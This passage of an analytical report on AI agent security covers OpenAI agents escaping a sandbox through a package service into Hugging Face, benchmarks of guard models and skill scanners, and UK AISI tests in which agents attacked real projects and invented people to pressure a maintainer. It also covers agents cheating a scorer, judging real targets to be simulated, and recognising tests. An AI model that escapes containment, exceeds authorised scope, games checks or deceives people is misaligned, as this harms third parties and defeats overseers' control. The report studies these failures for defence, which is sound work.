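| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin | Asked Hugging Face the next day whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data |
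| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of the service's credentials | Began stopping the tests, and linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July |

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend, because staff had already recognised both the messages and the misuse of the service. The leaders of the July response did not know how significant the messages were. They dealt with a break-in to one service, and the rebuild happened to erase the agents' notes. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the restart.

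On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet, but the agent then got out through the package service. Over the next few days, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories while looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, partly with language models that sort its security alerts, and made it public before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

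OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. This suggests agents were much more likely to look for a way around the rules when stuck. However, hard tasks also tend to run longer, and agents that reasoned longer were more likely to join the discussion, so these figures don't show how much of the difference came from being stuck and how much from running longer.

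The agents also had a reason to persist besides being stuck. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices by three researchers sent by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer did not make the check that worried the agents, so this work gained them nothing. An agent may therefore push against a sandbox because it has a false belief about what its task requires, and its developers could not have predicted this from the task alone.

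The outside investigation covers only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI defined as relevant, so the account of the missed warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI alone. That account is more believable because it is unflattering to the company, but it could still be incomplete.

### A bad sandbox or an unavoidable opening?

One explanation is that OpenAI built and ran this sandbox badly, and that a proper one would have held. Much of the record supports this. The service had its own route to the internet, and many agents shared a credential for it. OpenAI required microVMs for all such work only after the attack. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents also took over one of its machines through a publicly known kernel flaw.

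The service's settings may have contributed too. ToolsLib (2026), citing JFrog's release notes, reports that the newly fixed flaws could be combined into a critical attack if the service accepted anonymous users. Anonymous access is off by default and advised against in production. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents used the rebuilt service without logging in, which suggests that the setting was on.

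Some who favour this explanation benefit from it. JFrog looks better if people blame its customer's settings, and its own account places the flaws in "self-hosted" installations, which customers run themselves. Companies that sell sandboxes also benefit if the remedy is a better sandbox.

In reply, OpenAI can point out that JFrog did not know about the flaws the agents used to get out, so there was no fix to install. OpenAI also says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox beforehand. This account suits OpenAI because it sells these models and would rather the public hear about their skill than about its own poor engineering. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the company's first statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

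After any escape, investigators can find a mistake and blame the sandbox's construction. That explanation helps a buyer only if someone can tell good sandboxes from bad ones before they fail. OpenAI had already begun to strengthen its sandboxes when another model escaped in September.

The rival explanation is that useful agents need some outside service, and every service they may use extends their reach. A package service is useful because it can connect to places the agent cannot. If the agent finds a flaw in the service, it may be able to use those connections. The boundary therefore includes all the code in every service the agent can contact, as well as the sandbox. If each service independently has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of containing a flaw that the agent can find and use, ten services give the agent about a 40% chance of a way out (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

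The history of Artifactory fits this argument. After OpenAI blocked the flaw it had found in early July, the agents found others. ToolsLib reports that the release with JFrog's fixes is associated with eight separately numbered flaws credited to OpenAI. In September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) warned of another flaw that attackers were reportedly already using. This flaw affected versions newer than the July release, so a customer who had installed the July fixes promptly still needed another.

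A service can also extend an agent's reach even if its software has no flaws. The agents used the credential OpenAI had given them, and functions they had permission to use, to leave their first messages. Flawless software would not have prevented this, but giving agents read-only access would have. Some training runs also had access to a web service, separate from Artifactory, with controls on what agents could fetch. In late May, agents used it to publish files on Hugging Face.

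Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI also now treats shared services as possible routes out of the sandbox. It has a commercial reason to favour this view, because a problem every company faces reflects less badly on OpenAI than one it created.

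People who blame the sandbox's construction can answer that a service need not be as powerful as this one. Testers usually know which packages a task requires, so they can copy them into the sandbox beforehand and then disconnect the sandbox from the network. The NCSC prefers this arrangement for particularly risky work. An agent in such a sandbox could still attack its host, but it could not reach the internet through a flaw in a package service.

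This is a good answer for ExploitGym and tests like it. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from that research environment, which shows that the environment could work without it. The answer is much weaker for deployed agents, because new email can't be downloaded in advance and an agent that maintains software on GitHub has to reach GitHub. Even OpenAI's new rules let some high-risk work use a cached copy of internet material. So the July escape was probably avoidable, but a firm that uses an agent in daily work will still have to trust some services that the agent could use against it. The firm can reduce the danger by offering fewer services, removing functions the agent does not need, and limiting each service's access to what its job requires.

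### What a passed test shows

If a firm tests its own sandbox the way SandboxEscapeBench does and the newest model never escapes, the firm learns that the sandbox withstood the model's attempts to exploit the faults it tried, within the budget it had. That is useful, particularly if the same sandbox failed a month earlier, but it falls well short of showing that the sandbox is secure.

The range of faults a test covers matters most. SandboxEscapeBench tests the boundary between a container and its host, but not flaws in hypervisors or in other applications such as Artifactory. Even if OpenAI had fixed all 18 of the benchmark's planted weaknesses, its agents would still have had their route to the internet. A firm's test should therefore include every service the agent will be able to contact, with the same settings and credentials as in daily use.

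Results also become outdated quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than five months after it released Claude Opus 4.5, which escaped the sandbox in only about half of its runs.

The number of attempts also matters. By the calculation used earlier for clean runs, five failures in a row are compatible with a true escape rate of up to 45%. SandboxEscapeBench also tests one agent at a time, whereas about 1,200 agents took part in the July discussions and could share what they found. When Marchand and colleagues told Opus 4.5 which weakness a task contained, its success on the hard tasks roughly doubled. One agent's discovery can therefore make escape easier for later agents, and a firm that plans to run a thousand agents has to test for that too.

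## Do guard models and scanners catch enough without too many false alarms?

A firm that can't close every route out of its sandbox needs to notice when an agent takes one. A guard model's usefulness for this depends on how much harm it misses and how much harmless work it flags. Researchers estimate both by testing guards on recorded agent runs already labelled safe or unsafe. According to *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a Mozilla.ai post, such recordings are easier to find for planted instructions than for faulty tool calls, because developers usually test tool calls in a live environment. Several newer test sets cover both planted instructions and faulty tool calls.

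### Results on recorded runs

*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general-purpose models and 7 specialized guards on more than 1,000 recorded agent runs. The researchers took runs in which an agent had completed its task correctly and used a program to insert one of 12 risks into each, such as a planted instruction, a leaked access key or a call to a tool that doesn't exist. Each recording stops at the risky step, so the guard has to judge an action before it takes effect, as an action gate does.

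When the prompt asked only whether a run was safe or unsafe, many systems gave nearly the same answer every time. A small general model, Qwen3-1.7B, flagged almost all the harmful runs but also every harmless one. Meta's Llama Guard flagged fewer than 20% of the harmful runs and under 3% of the harmless ones. Google Cloud's commercial guard flagged over 85% of the harmful runs and 80% of the harmless ones. Chen and colleagues average each system's accuracy on harmful and harmless runs, so guessing scores 50%. No system scored above 65% on this question.

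The wording of the question made a large difference. Giving Qwen3-14B four broad kinds of risk to choose from cut its false-alarm rate from 86% to 16%, and it still caught over 80% of the harmful runs. But the same change made GPT-5 mini miss most of the harmful runs. A firm therefore has to test the exact model and prompt it plans to use.

Agents mostly write their tool calls in JSON, a format of nested labels and values. Scores on TraceSafe-Bench correlated strongly (0.79) with scores on a test of describing structured data accurately, and hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that try to make a chatbot break its rules. The researchers conclude that a guard must be able to parse the record to recognise a risk in it, which is plausible, although a correlation across so few systems can't establish the cause. Whatever the cause, a good score at blocking jailbreaks is poor evidence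 that a guard can supervise an agent.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses complete runs, 497 unsafe and 503 safe, with an average of nine turns. In some of them, a risk that appears early has no effect until several turns later. GPT-5.4 caught 87.1% of the unsafe runs, or 433, and 68.5% of its flags were correct. That implies about 632 flags in total, of which about 199 were false, so GPT-5.4 flagged about 40% of the safe runs. By the same calculation, AgentDoG, a guard from the same laboratory as the test, caught 89% of the unsafe runs and flagged 61% of the safe ones.

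These tests include many attacks, but an agent can also cause harm when nobody is attacking it. It might book a hotel when the user only asked for a comparison, or report that an email was sent after the email tool returned an error. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, collected 596 runs of this kind and their safe counterparts, with an average length of 24 steps. Of the 536 synthetic runs, 400 are risky. The published scores on those runs imply these rates:

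| System | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people (average of three) | 95% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 12% |
| AgentDoG-Qwen-7B | 96% | 93% |
| ShieldAgent | 81% | 74% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 11% | 9% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 1% | 0% |

AgentDoG was right 73% of the time, slightly less than the 75% that a guard would score by flagging every run. The specialized guards used their makers' standard prompts, which weren't written for this task, so the results show how the guards perform without adaptation, not the best they could do. People also raised false alarms, which suggests that some cases are hard to classify.

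Whole runs are easier to judge than unfinished ones. Wang and colleagues also cut off the risky runs after the first risky action and mixed them with an equal number of safe partial runs. By the same calculation, Sonnet 4.6 caught only 40% of the risky ones, with a false-alarm rate of about 7%. A firm that wants to block actions should expect recall closer to 40% than to the 88% for complete runs.

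A small guard can do much better on a task it was trained for. PolicyGuardBench, described earlier, tests whether a guard can tell if an agent broke a written policy. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, report that their own guard, PolicyGuard-4B, was right 90.1% of the time, about as often as a general model with 70 billion parameters. If the test portion has the same share of violations as the full set, that implies the guard caught about 82% of violations and wrongly flagged about 4% of compliant cases. The versions of Llama Guard they tested flagged either nearly everything or nearly nothing.

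PolicyGuard-4B was still right about 91% of the time on websites left out of its training, so it had not merely memorised the sites. But when people relabelled 287 of the examples, they agreed with the original labels only 89.8% of the time, so a guard that scores 90% may be close to the limit of what those labels can measure.

### Why test sets make guards look good

Harmful runs are far more common in most of these test sets than in ordinary work. About three-quarters of HINTBench's synthetic runs are risky, and roughly nine-tenths of the runs in TraceSafe-Bench are harmful. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a version of ATBench for OpenClaw, in which 59% of runs are unsafe, and one for Codex, in which 50% are. Researchers need many harmful cases to measure recall well, but this mix makes precision much higher than it would be in ordinary work.

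A comparison of commercial guards illustrates the effect. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, tested four products on 852 harmful and 166 harmless pieces of text:

| Guard | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 96.5% | 9.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 12.7% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 87.2% | 10.2% |
| Azure Content Safety | 83.9% | 14.5% |

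The researchers work for Beijing Caizhi Tech, which appears to make DKnownAI Guard, since they call the other three "competing products". They also relabelled every entry, which determined what counted as a mistake. DKnownAI Guard raised only one fewer false alarm than AWS, 16 compared with 17. By a standard calculation, 16 false alarms in 166 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 6% to 15%.

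On this set, 98% of DKnownAI Guard's flags were correct. But 84% of the entries were harmful, so a guard that flagged every entry would have had 84% precision and perfect recall. The guard's false-alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary business text, because the harmless entries in this set resemble attacks. They all came from collections of attacks and harmful requests, and reviewers judged that they posed no real threat. Many entries were requests for hateful or violent content, which are a poor test of how well a guard judges tool calls.

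Some test sets leave out the hardest cases. For HINTBench, three people reviewed 1,147 candidate runs, and the researchers kept only those that all three accepted. The reviewers disagreed about 29% of the candidates. Excluding these runs gives the test cleaner labels, but a deployed guard model has to judge such cases too.

The effect of length is less clear. In TraceSafe-Bench, systems did better on runs of 15 or more steps than on runs of about five, perhaps because a longer record contains more of the agent's behaviour. But a guard that checks every action has more chances to raise a false alarm in a long run. If it flags 0.4% of harmless actions, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 4% in a run of nine actions and 55% in a run of 200. A test on short runs would therefore greatly understate how often the guard interrupts long runs.

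### When one action in 10,000 is harmful

Suppose a firm's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful (an invented figure). If DKnownAI Guard's rates held for these actions, it would catch about 96 of the harmful ones. It would also flag 9.6% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 96,000, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be for a harmful action.

The table compares this with Anthropic's published rates for Claude Code's guard and with two invented guards that have DKnownAI's recall but fewer false alarms:

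| Guard | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96.5% recall, 9.6% false-alarm rate (DKnownAI) | 96 | 96,000 | 0.1% |
| 83% recall, 0.4% false-alarm rate (Anthropic) | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 96.5% recall, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 96 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 96.5% recall, 0.01% false-alarm rate | 96 | 100 | 49% |

An alarm multiplies the odds that an action is harmful by the guard's recall divided by its false-alarm rate. For DKnownAI Guard this ratio is about 10, so an alarm raises the odds from about 1 in 10,000 to only about 1 in 1,000, which is why precision stays so low. For half the alarms to be real, the ratio would have to be about 10,000. Raising recall from 96.5% to 100% would barely increase it, so the false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly 0.01%.

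At one minute per alarm, a person would need about 1,600 hours to check DKnownAI Guard's alarms. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, they would need about 18 hours. Reviewers who see thousands of alarms, almost all of them false, are also likely to become careless, as users do with permission prompts.

Error rates from daily use are scarce, and the published ones come from the guards' makers. Anthropic's recall figure is based on only 52 harmful actions, so its guard's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In OpenAI's illustration of Auto-review, the reviewer denied seven actions. Even if all seven denials were mistakes, they would make up under 0.1% of all actions. That is encouraging, but most of the actions never reached the reviewer, and the illustration doesn't report what share of harmful actions the reviewer caught.

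Most test sets are too small to confirm a false-alarm rate that low. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless cases with no alarms, but ATBench has only 503 safe runs and HINTBench has 166. By the calculation used earlier for clean runs, a guard that raised no alarms on HINTBench's 166 could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.8%. PolicyGuardBench has enough harmless cases, but it covers only whether an agent followed a written policy.

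A firm can estimate a guard's false-alarm rate by running the guard in logging mode on its own agents' actions. Nearly all of those actions will be harmless, so the share flagged will be close to that rate. Measuring recall is harder because the firm has to add cases it knows to be harmful, and the result depends on which ones it chooses.

### Scanners, flaws and malice

The same arithmetic applies to a registry. Suppose developers submit 10,000 skills, 30 of them malicious, and a scanner catches 27 of those (all figures are invented). At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the scanner would also flag about 100 harmless skills, and roughly one flag in five would be correct. At 15%, it would flag about 1,500 harmless skills, and fewer than one flag in 50 would be correct.

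Tencent Zhuque Lab (2026), the Chinese technology company's security laboratory, worked with researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, to release SkillTrustBench, which measures such errors using 5,520 labelled cases across nine attack categories. The laboratory reports that a scanner built on a language model can judge skills quite differently when its maker changes the model. An error rate measured before a model update may therefore be wrong after it.

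Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard* compares models by running each one inside AI-Infra-Guard, Tencent's own scanner. This isolates the effect of the model, but a model that does well there may do worse in another company's scanner. The leaderboard also counts both "suspicious" and "malicious" skills as risky, so high recall shows that a scanner flags risky skills, but not that it can tell suspicious ones from malicious ones.

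A flaw and a malicious skill need different responses. A flaw is a weakness that somebody else could exploit, and the skill's author can repair it. If the author meant to cause harm, the registry should remove the skill. A count of "unsafe" skills that mixes the two can lead readers to think that many authors are malicious when most are only careless.

Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* gives figures that help to separate them. Snyk, which sells a scanner, compared how often its detectors flagged all the skills on ClawHub and a set of skills confirmed as malicious:

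| What the detector looks for | All ClawHub skills | Confirmed malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2.6% | 91% |
| Malicious code | 5.3% | 100% |
| Suspicious downloads | 10.9% | 100% |
| Problems with credentials | 7.1% | 63% |
| Access to money | 8.7% | 10% |

A prompt-injection flag was 35 times as common among the malicious skills as across the registry, so it is a strong reason to suspect malice. Access to money was almost equally common in both groups, so users can infer almost nothing from it about the author's intentions, but it can still help them decide how much to trust the skill with. If Snyk used the same detectors to find the malicious skills, the 100% figures overstate how well those detectors would find new ones.

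A scanner may correctly find a risky pattern in a skill that has a good reason for it, as when an installer downloads a program. ramimac.me's *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark*, which compares eight scanners, puts these cases in a separate category, the "benign true positive". Counting them as successes makes a scanner look precise even though an administrator who acted on the flags would remove useful skills.

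The benchmark ranks skills by total score, with four points for each critical finding and one for each minor finding, so a skill with five minor findings ranks above a skill with one critical finding. A large, untidy but honest skill can easily outrank a short malicious one. An administrator with limited time should therefore start with the most serious single finding, not the highest total.

### Reading text that an attacker wrote

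An attacker can choose much of what a guard or scanner reads, because an agent's record can include web pages, emails and tool results from strangers, and a skill's text is written entirely by its author. A language model that judges this material receives it together with its own instructions, so it may follow instructions planted in the material, just as an agent may. Version checks and pattern rules avoid this problem because they treat the material only as data.

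A hijacked guard model that has no tools and only gives verdicts can do less damage than a hijacked agent, but a wrong verdict may be all the attacker needs. Anthropic reduces this danger by keeping tool results away from Claude Code's guard. A scanner can't do this, because it has to inspect material from strangers.

The benchmarks above measure this weakness poorly. In TraceSafe-Bench, for example, the planted instructions are meant to redirect the agent, and an attacker can't revise them after seeing a guard's answer. The benchmark's recall figures therefore cover only attacks that weren't adapted to the guard being tested. Testers who adapt their methods have got past published defences, including public skill scanners, as Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports.

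### How defenders of guards reply

People who favour guards can accept this arithmetic and still recommend them, because the disruption a false alarm causes depends on what happens next. If a gate refuses an action and the agent tries a safer one, nobody has to read the alarm. With Anthropic's rates and one harmful action in 10,000, the guard would block about 48 harmless actions for each harmful one. Blocking is worthwhile if a harmful action would be worse than 48 interruptions, and losing a production database is far worse than that. With DKnownAI Guard's rates, there would be about 1,000 interruptions for each harmful action blocked. That many could still be acceptable for a few irreversible actions, but hardly for every command an agent runs.

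Guards can also force attackers to make more attempts. If a guard stopped 83% of attempts, an attacker would need about six on average instead of one, and each failure could alert the defenders. But ten independent attempts would still have an 84% chance of at least one success. Forcing extra attempts therefore protects a firm mainly if somebody responds to the early alerts, and thousands of false alarms make a response less likely.

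The best argument for guard models is that recall measured on an agent's past ordinary mistakes should remain informative as long as the agent and its work stay similar, because an agent that misreads a request isn't trying to get past the guard. HINTBench gives reason to doubt that a specialized guard will catch such mistakes without adaptation, but general models did considerably better, and Anthropic built its guard from a general model.

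A guard must also improve what the agent achieves, and there is less evidence that guards do this. In a simulated trial by Wen and colleagues, PolicyGuard-4B checked a web agent's actions before they ran. The share of tasks the agent completed without breaking a policy rose from 10.20% to 16.33%. Those percentages match 5 and 8 successes in 49 tasks, so the gain may be only three tasks.

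## Do checks made before use predict behaviour in use?

To judge whether a guard is worth having, a firm needs to know how often its agent will attempt something harmful. The calculations above relied on an invented rate. The firm would prefer to measure the rate in a test before deploying the agent. In July 2026, AISI unintentionally ran a test that produced such a rate.

### A test that reached real people

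AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. Each agent had to break into simulated networks and retrieve a flag. The agents had internet access to download tools, and the developers' filters against cyberattack were off.

AISI later found that agents in 10 of the runs had acted against real people and organizations. It catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from a single Mythos 5 agent's long effort to insert malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test. The agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

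No agent broke out of its sandbox or tried to. The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, as intended, and AISI had deliberately provided the internet connection. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, fairly criticised the set-up, calling the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and the missing filters. But the set-up can't fully explain the attacks, because the other five models made none in their 44 runs.

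The instructions were also incomplete. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but gave no rules for dealing with people on the internet. In Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier says the conduct went beyond the assignment but broke no explicit prohibition. The faulty prompts in some runs can explain only part of the conduct, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

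AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. The test had no monitoring of its own, and AISI accepts that this might have detected the behaviour sooner. AISI is now adding such monitoring, and testers must justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

AISI also arranged for METR to review the incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and to ask whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances. AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), reports that AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR. Until METR's review appears, the explanations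 come mainly from AISI, which designed the test, and from the companies that made the models.

### What the rate is worth

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If the true rate is *p*, the observed share will usually fall within 1.96 standard errors of it, so the plausible values of *p* are those for which

|0.082 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/122)

Solving this gives a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. The same calculation for each group of models gives very different results:

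| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The 8.2% figure depends on the mix of models AISI tested, and it would probably have been higher with more runs of Mythos 5. The rates for single models are also hard to compare. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) points out that AISI's report does not establish that it tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol under matching conditions.

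The intervals also assume that the runs were independent, but some runs influenced others. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. If several of the nine Mythos 5 runs grew out of one agent's idea, they count as fewer than nine independent observations, and the true uncertainty is greater than the table shows.

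The rate also depends on whether it is counted per run or per message. According to the news site The Record, AISI reviewed more than 212,000 messages from these runs, or about 1,700 per run. The 19 catalogued actions amount to about one per 11,000 messages, although a single action could span many messages. A firm whose agents handle short requests therefore has no reason to expect trouble in 8% of them.

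Similar incidents occurred in other tests that summer. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during cyber tests, after a misconfiguration left an outside company's testing environment connected to the internet (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). DHInsights reports that in one case a malicious package ran on 15 real systems, and that a Meta model breached an outside company during a test. Järviniemi and colleagues also mention an incident with a Google model.

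These cases, together with that of OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, show that the problem isn't limited to one developer. Calculating how often it occurs would also require counting the runs without incidents. METR (2026), for example, reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### Repeating the failure in a simulation

AISI then recreated the situation without any real people in it. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which an agent faces a hard hacking challenge after earlier attempts have failed, and appears to have internet access. A second model, usually Claude Opus 5, made up the result of every command, so nothing the agent did could reach a real system. The researchers ran each scenario five times with the developers'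 filters off.

GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack on an outside software project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Some runs reached their limit while the agent was stuck at an earlier stage, so longer runs could have produced higher rates. But the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour, and they expect OpenAI's filters would have blocked much of it. The 29.2% therefore doesn't measure how often Astra would attack outside software during ordinary work.

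The researchers took the ten scenarios in which Astra had overstepped most in early testing and added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). This supports AISI's view that clearer instructions might have helped in July, although they would probably not have been enough. A firm whose instructions differ from the tester's by one sentence may therefore see a very different rate of complete attacks.

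The simulation's replies to questions also affected the results. In 82% of the runs on those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific. The reply was always the same automated instruction to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of the runs Astra treated this as approval. These conditions are closer to those at a firm that leaves its agents unattended, so a firm with somebody available to say no could expect fewer attacks.

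Järviniemi and colleagues later ran the 100 scenarios on eight models and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party:

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

In AISI's simulation, Mythos 5 overstepped far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, as it had in July. AISI built the simulation after the incident and modelled it on what had happened, so the agreement doesn't show that a test can predict which models will overstep more in use, even if it can't predict how often.

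OpenAI also tested whether agents stay within their authorized targets, but reached the opposite conclusion about which model is safer. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI concludes from its alignment evaluations that Astra breaks such limits less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, OpenAI added to Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

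### What a model answers and what it does

Asking a model how it would behave is far easier than building a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues tested how well a model's answers match what it does. In long runs, the record becomes too long for a model to read at once, so the software running the model periodically replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the Mythos 5 agent submitted its malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, then let the model continue in a simulation.

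After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An operator would normally put such an order in the instructions, not in a summary of earlier work, so these runs may understate how well Mythos 5 obeys a direct prohibition.

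Five other models also often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would cause harm. For some of them, the gap between answers and actions depended on the exact question. A firm should therefore give little weight to a model's good answers about hypothetical cases when deciding what the model may do unattended.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently in a test if it notices that its surroundings are artificial. It may attack targets because it thinks they are fake, when it would have left real ones alone, and the test will then overstate the danger. The test will understate the danger if the model behaves better than usual because it thinks somebody is testing its conduct.

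In 89% of runs in AISI's simulation, Astra's written reasoning included the claim that the results of its commands were fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Some of Astra's high attack rate may therefore come from a correct belief that nobody could get hurt. But Souly and colleagues found that Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. It sometimes cited errors that didn't exist. In one case, it miscounted a 64-character string as having 63 characters and called it suspicious.

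An agent's statements that it is in a simulation may be justifications for the attack more than causes of it. In July, Mythos 5 repeatedly described real people as part of the exercise, often for reasons that didn't support the conclusion, such as a file in the project written for an AI coding assistant. Järviniemi and colleagues found some clearly invalid arguments, all of them for the view that the maintainer was simulated, and that view would have allowed the agent to continue. They therefore advise testers to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model states that it is in a simulation.

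Some good results may also arise because models recognise that they are being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked rarely or never, considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

Suppose that a model recognises 80% of its test runs and always behaves well in them, but oversteps in 5% of the others (invented figures). Its failure rate will be 1% in the test and 5% in use. If the model passes all of 500 runs, only the 100 it didn't recognise are evidence of how it will behave in use, so the upper bound on its failure rate there is 3% rather than 0.6%.

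Testers can't simply correct for this, because they don't know how often a model recognises a test. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible test in 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards, it identified the purpose in 45%. It may have detected signs of a test without mentioning them, or the question may have prompted its answer.

Hiding the signs of a test is also difficult. In April 2026, UK AISI described an experiment in which it ran the agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

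### Errors that do not cancel

AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, shows how one test can both overstate and understate danger. It simulates a well-defended company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished.

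Several conditions made the task easier than a real intrusion. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists a configuration error that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, a Windows protection that AISI turned off because it worked badly in the virtual machines, and the absence of security staff. The developers' filters were also off. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization.

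Other conditions made the task harder. AISI disabled internet access, which prevented a repeat of the July incident but also removed something a real attacker would have. AISI notes that better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could all improve the results. A tester who stopped after ten hours would have missed at least half of the solutions, because the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Haigh notes that the simulated network may also be more secure than many real ones.

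Nobody has measured the size of these errors, so there is no reason to assume that they cancel out. Repeating the test with the configuration error fixed would show how much that error contributed. AISI also plans a version of the test with separate starting points inside and outside the network.

Practical obstacles can also make a model look better behaved than it is. In the simulated supply-chain scenarios, neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, not the limits of its assignment, while Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A firm that gives GPT-5.5 better tools may remove the obstacles that kept it from trying.

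### Components that change after a scan

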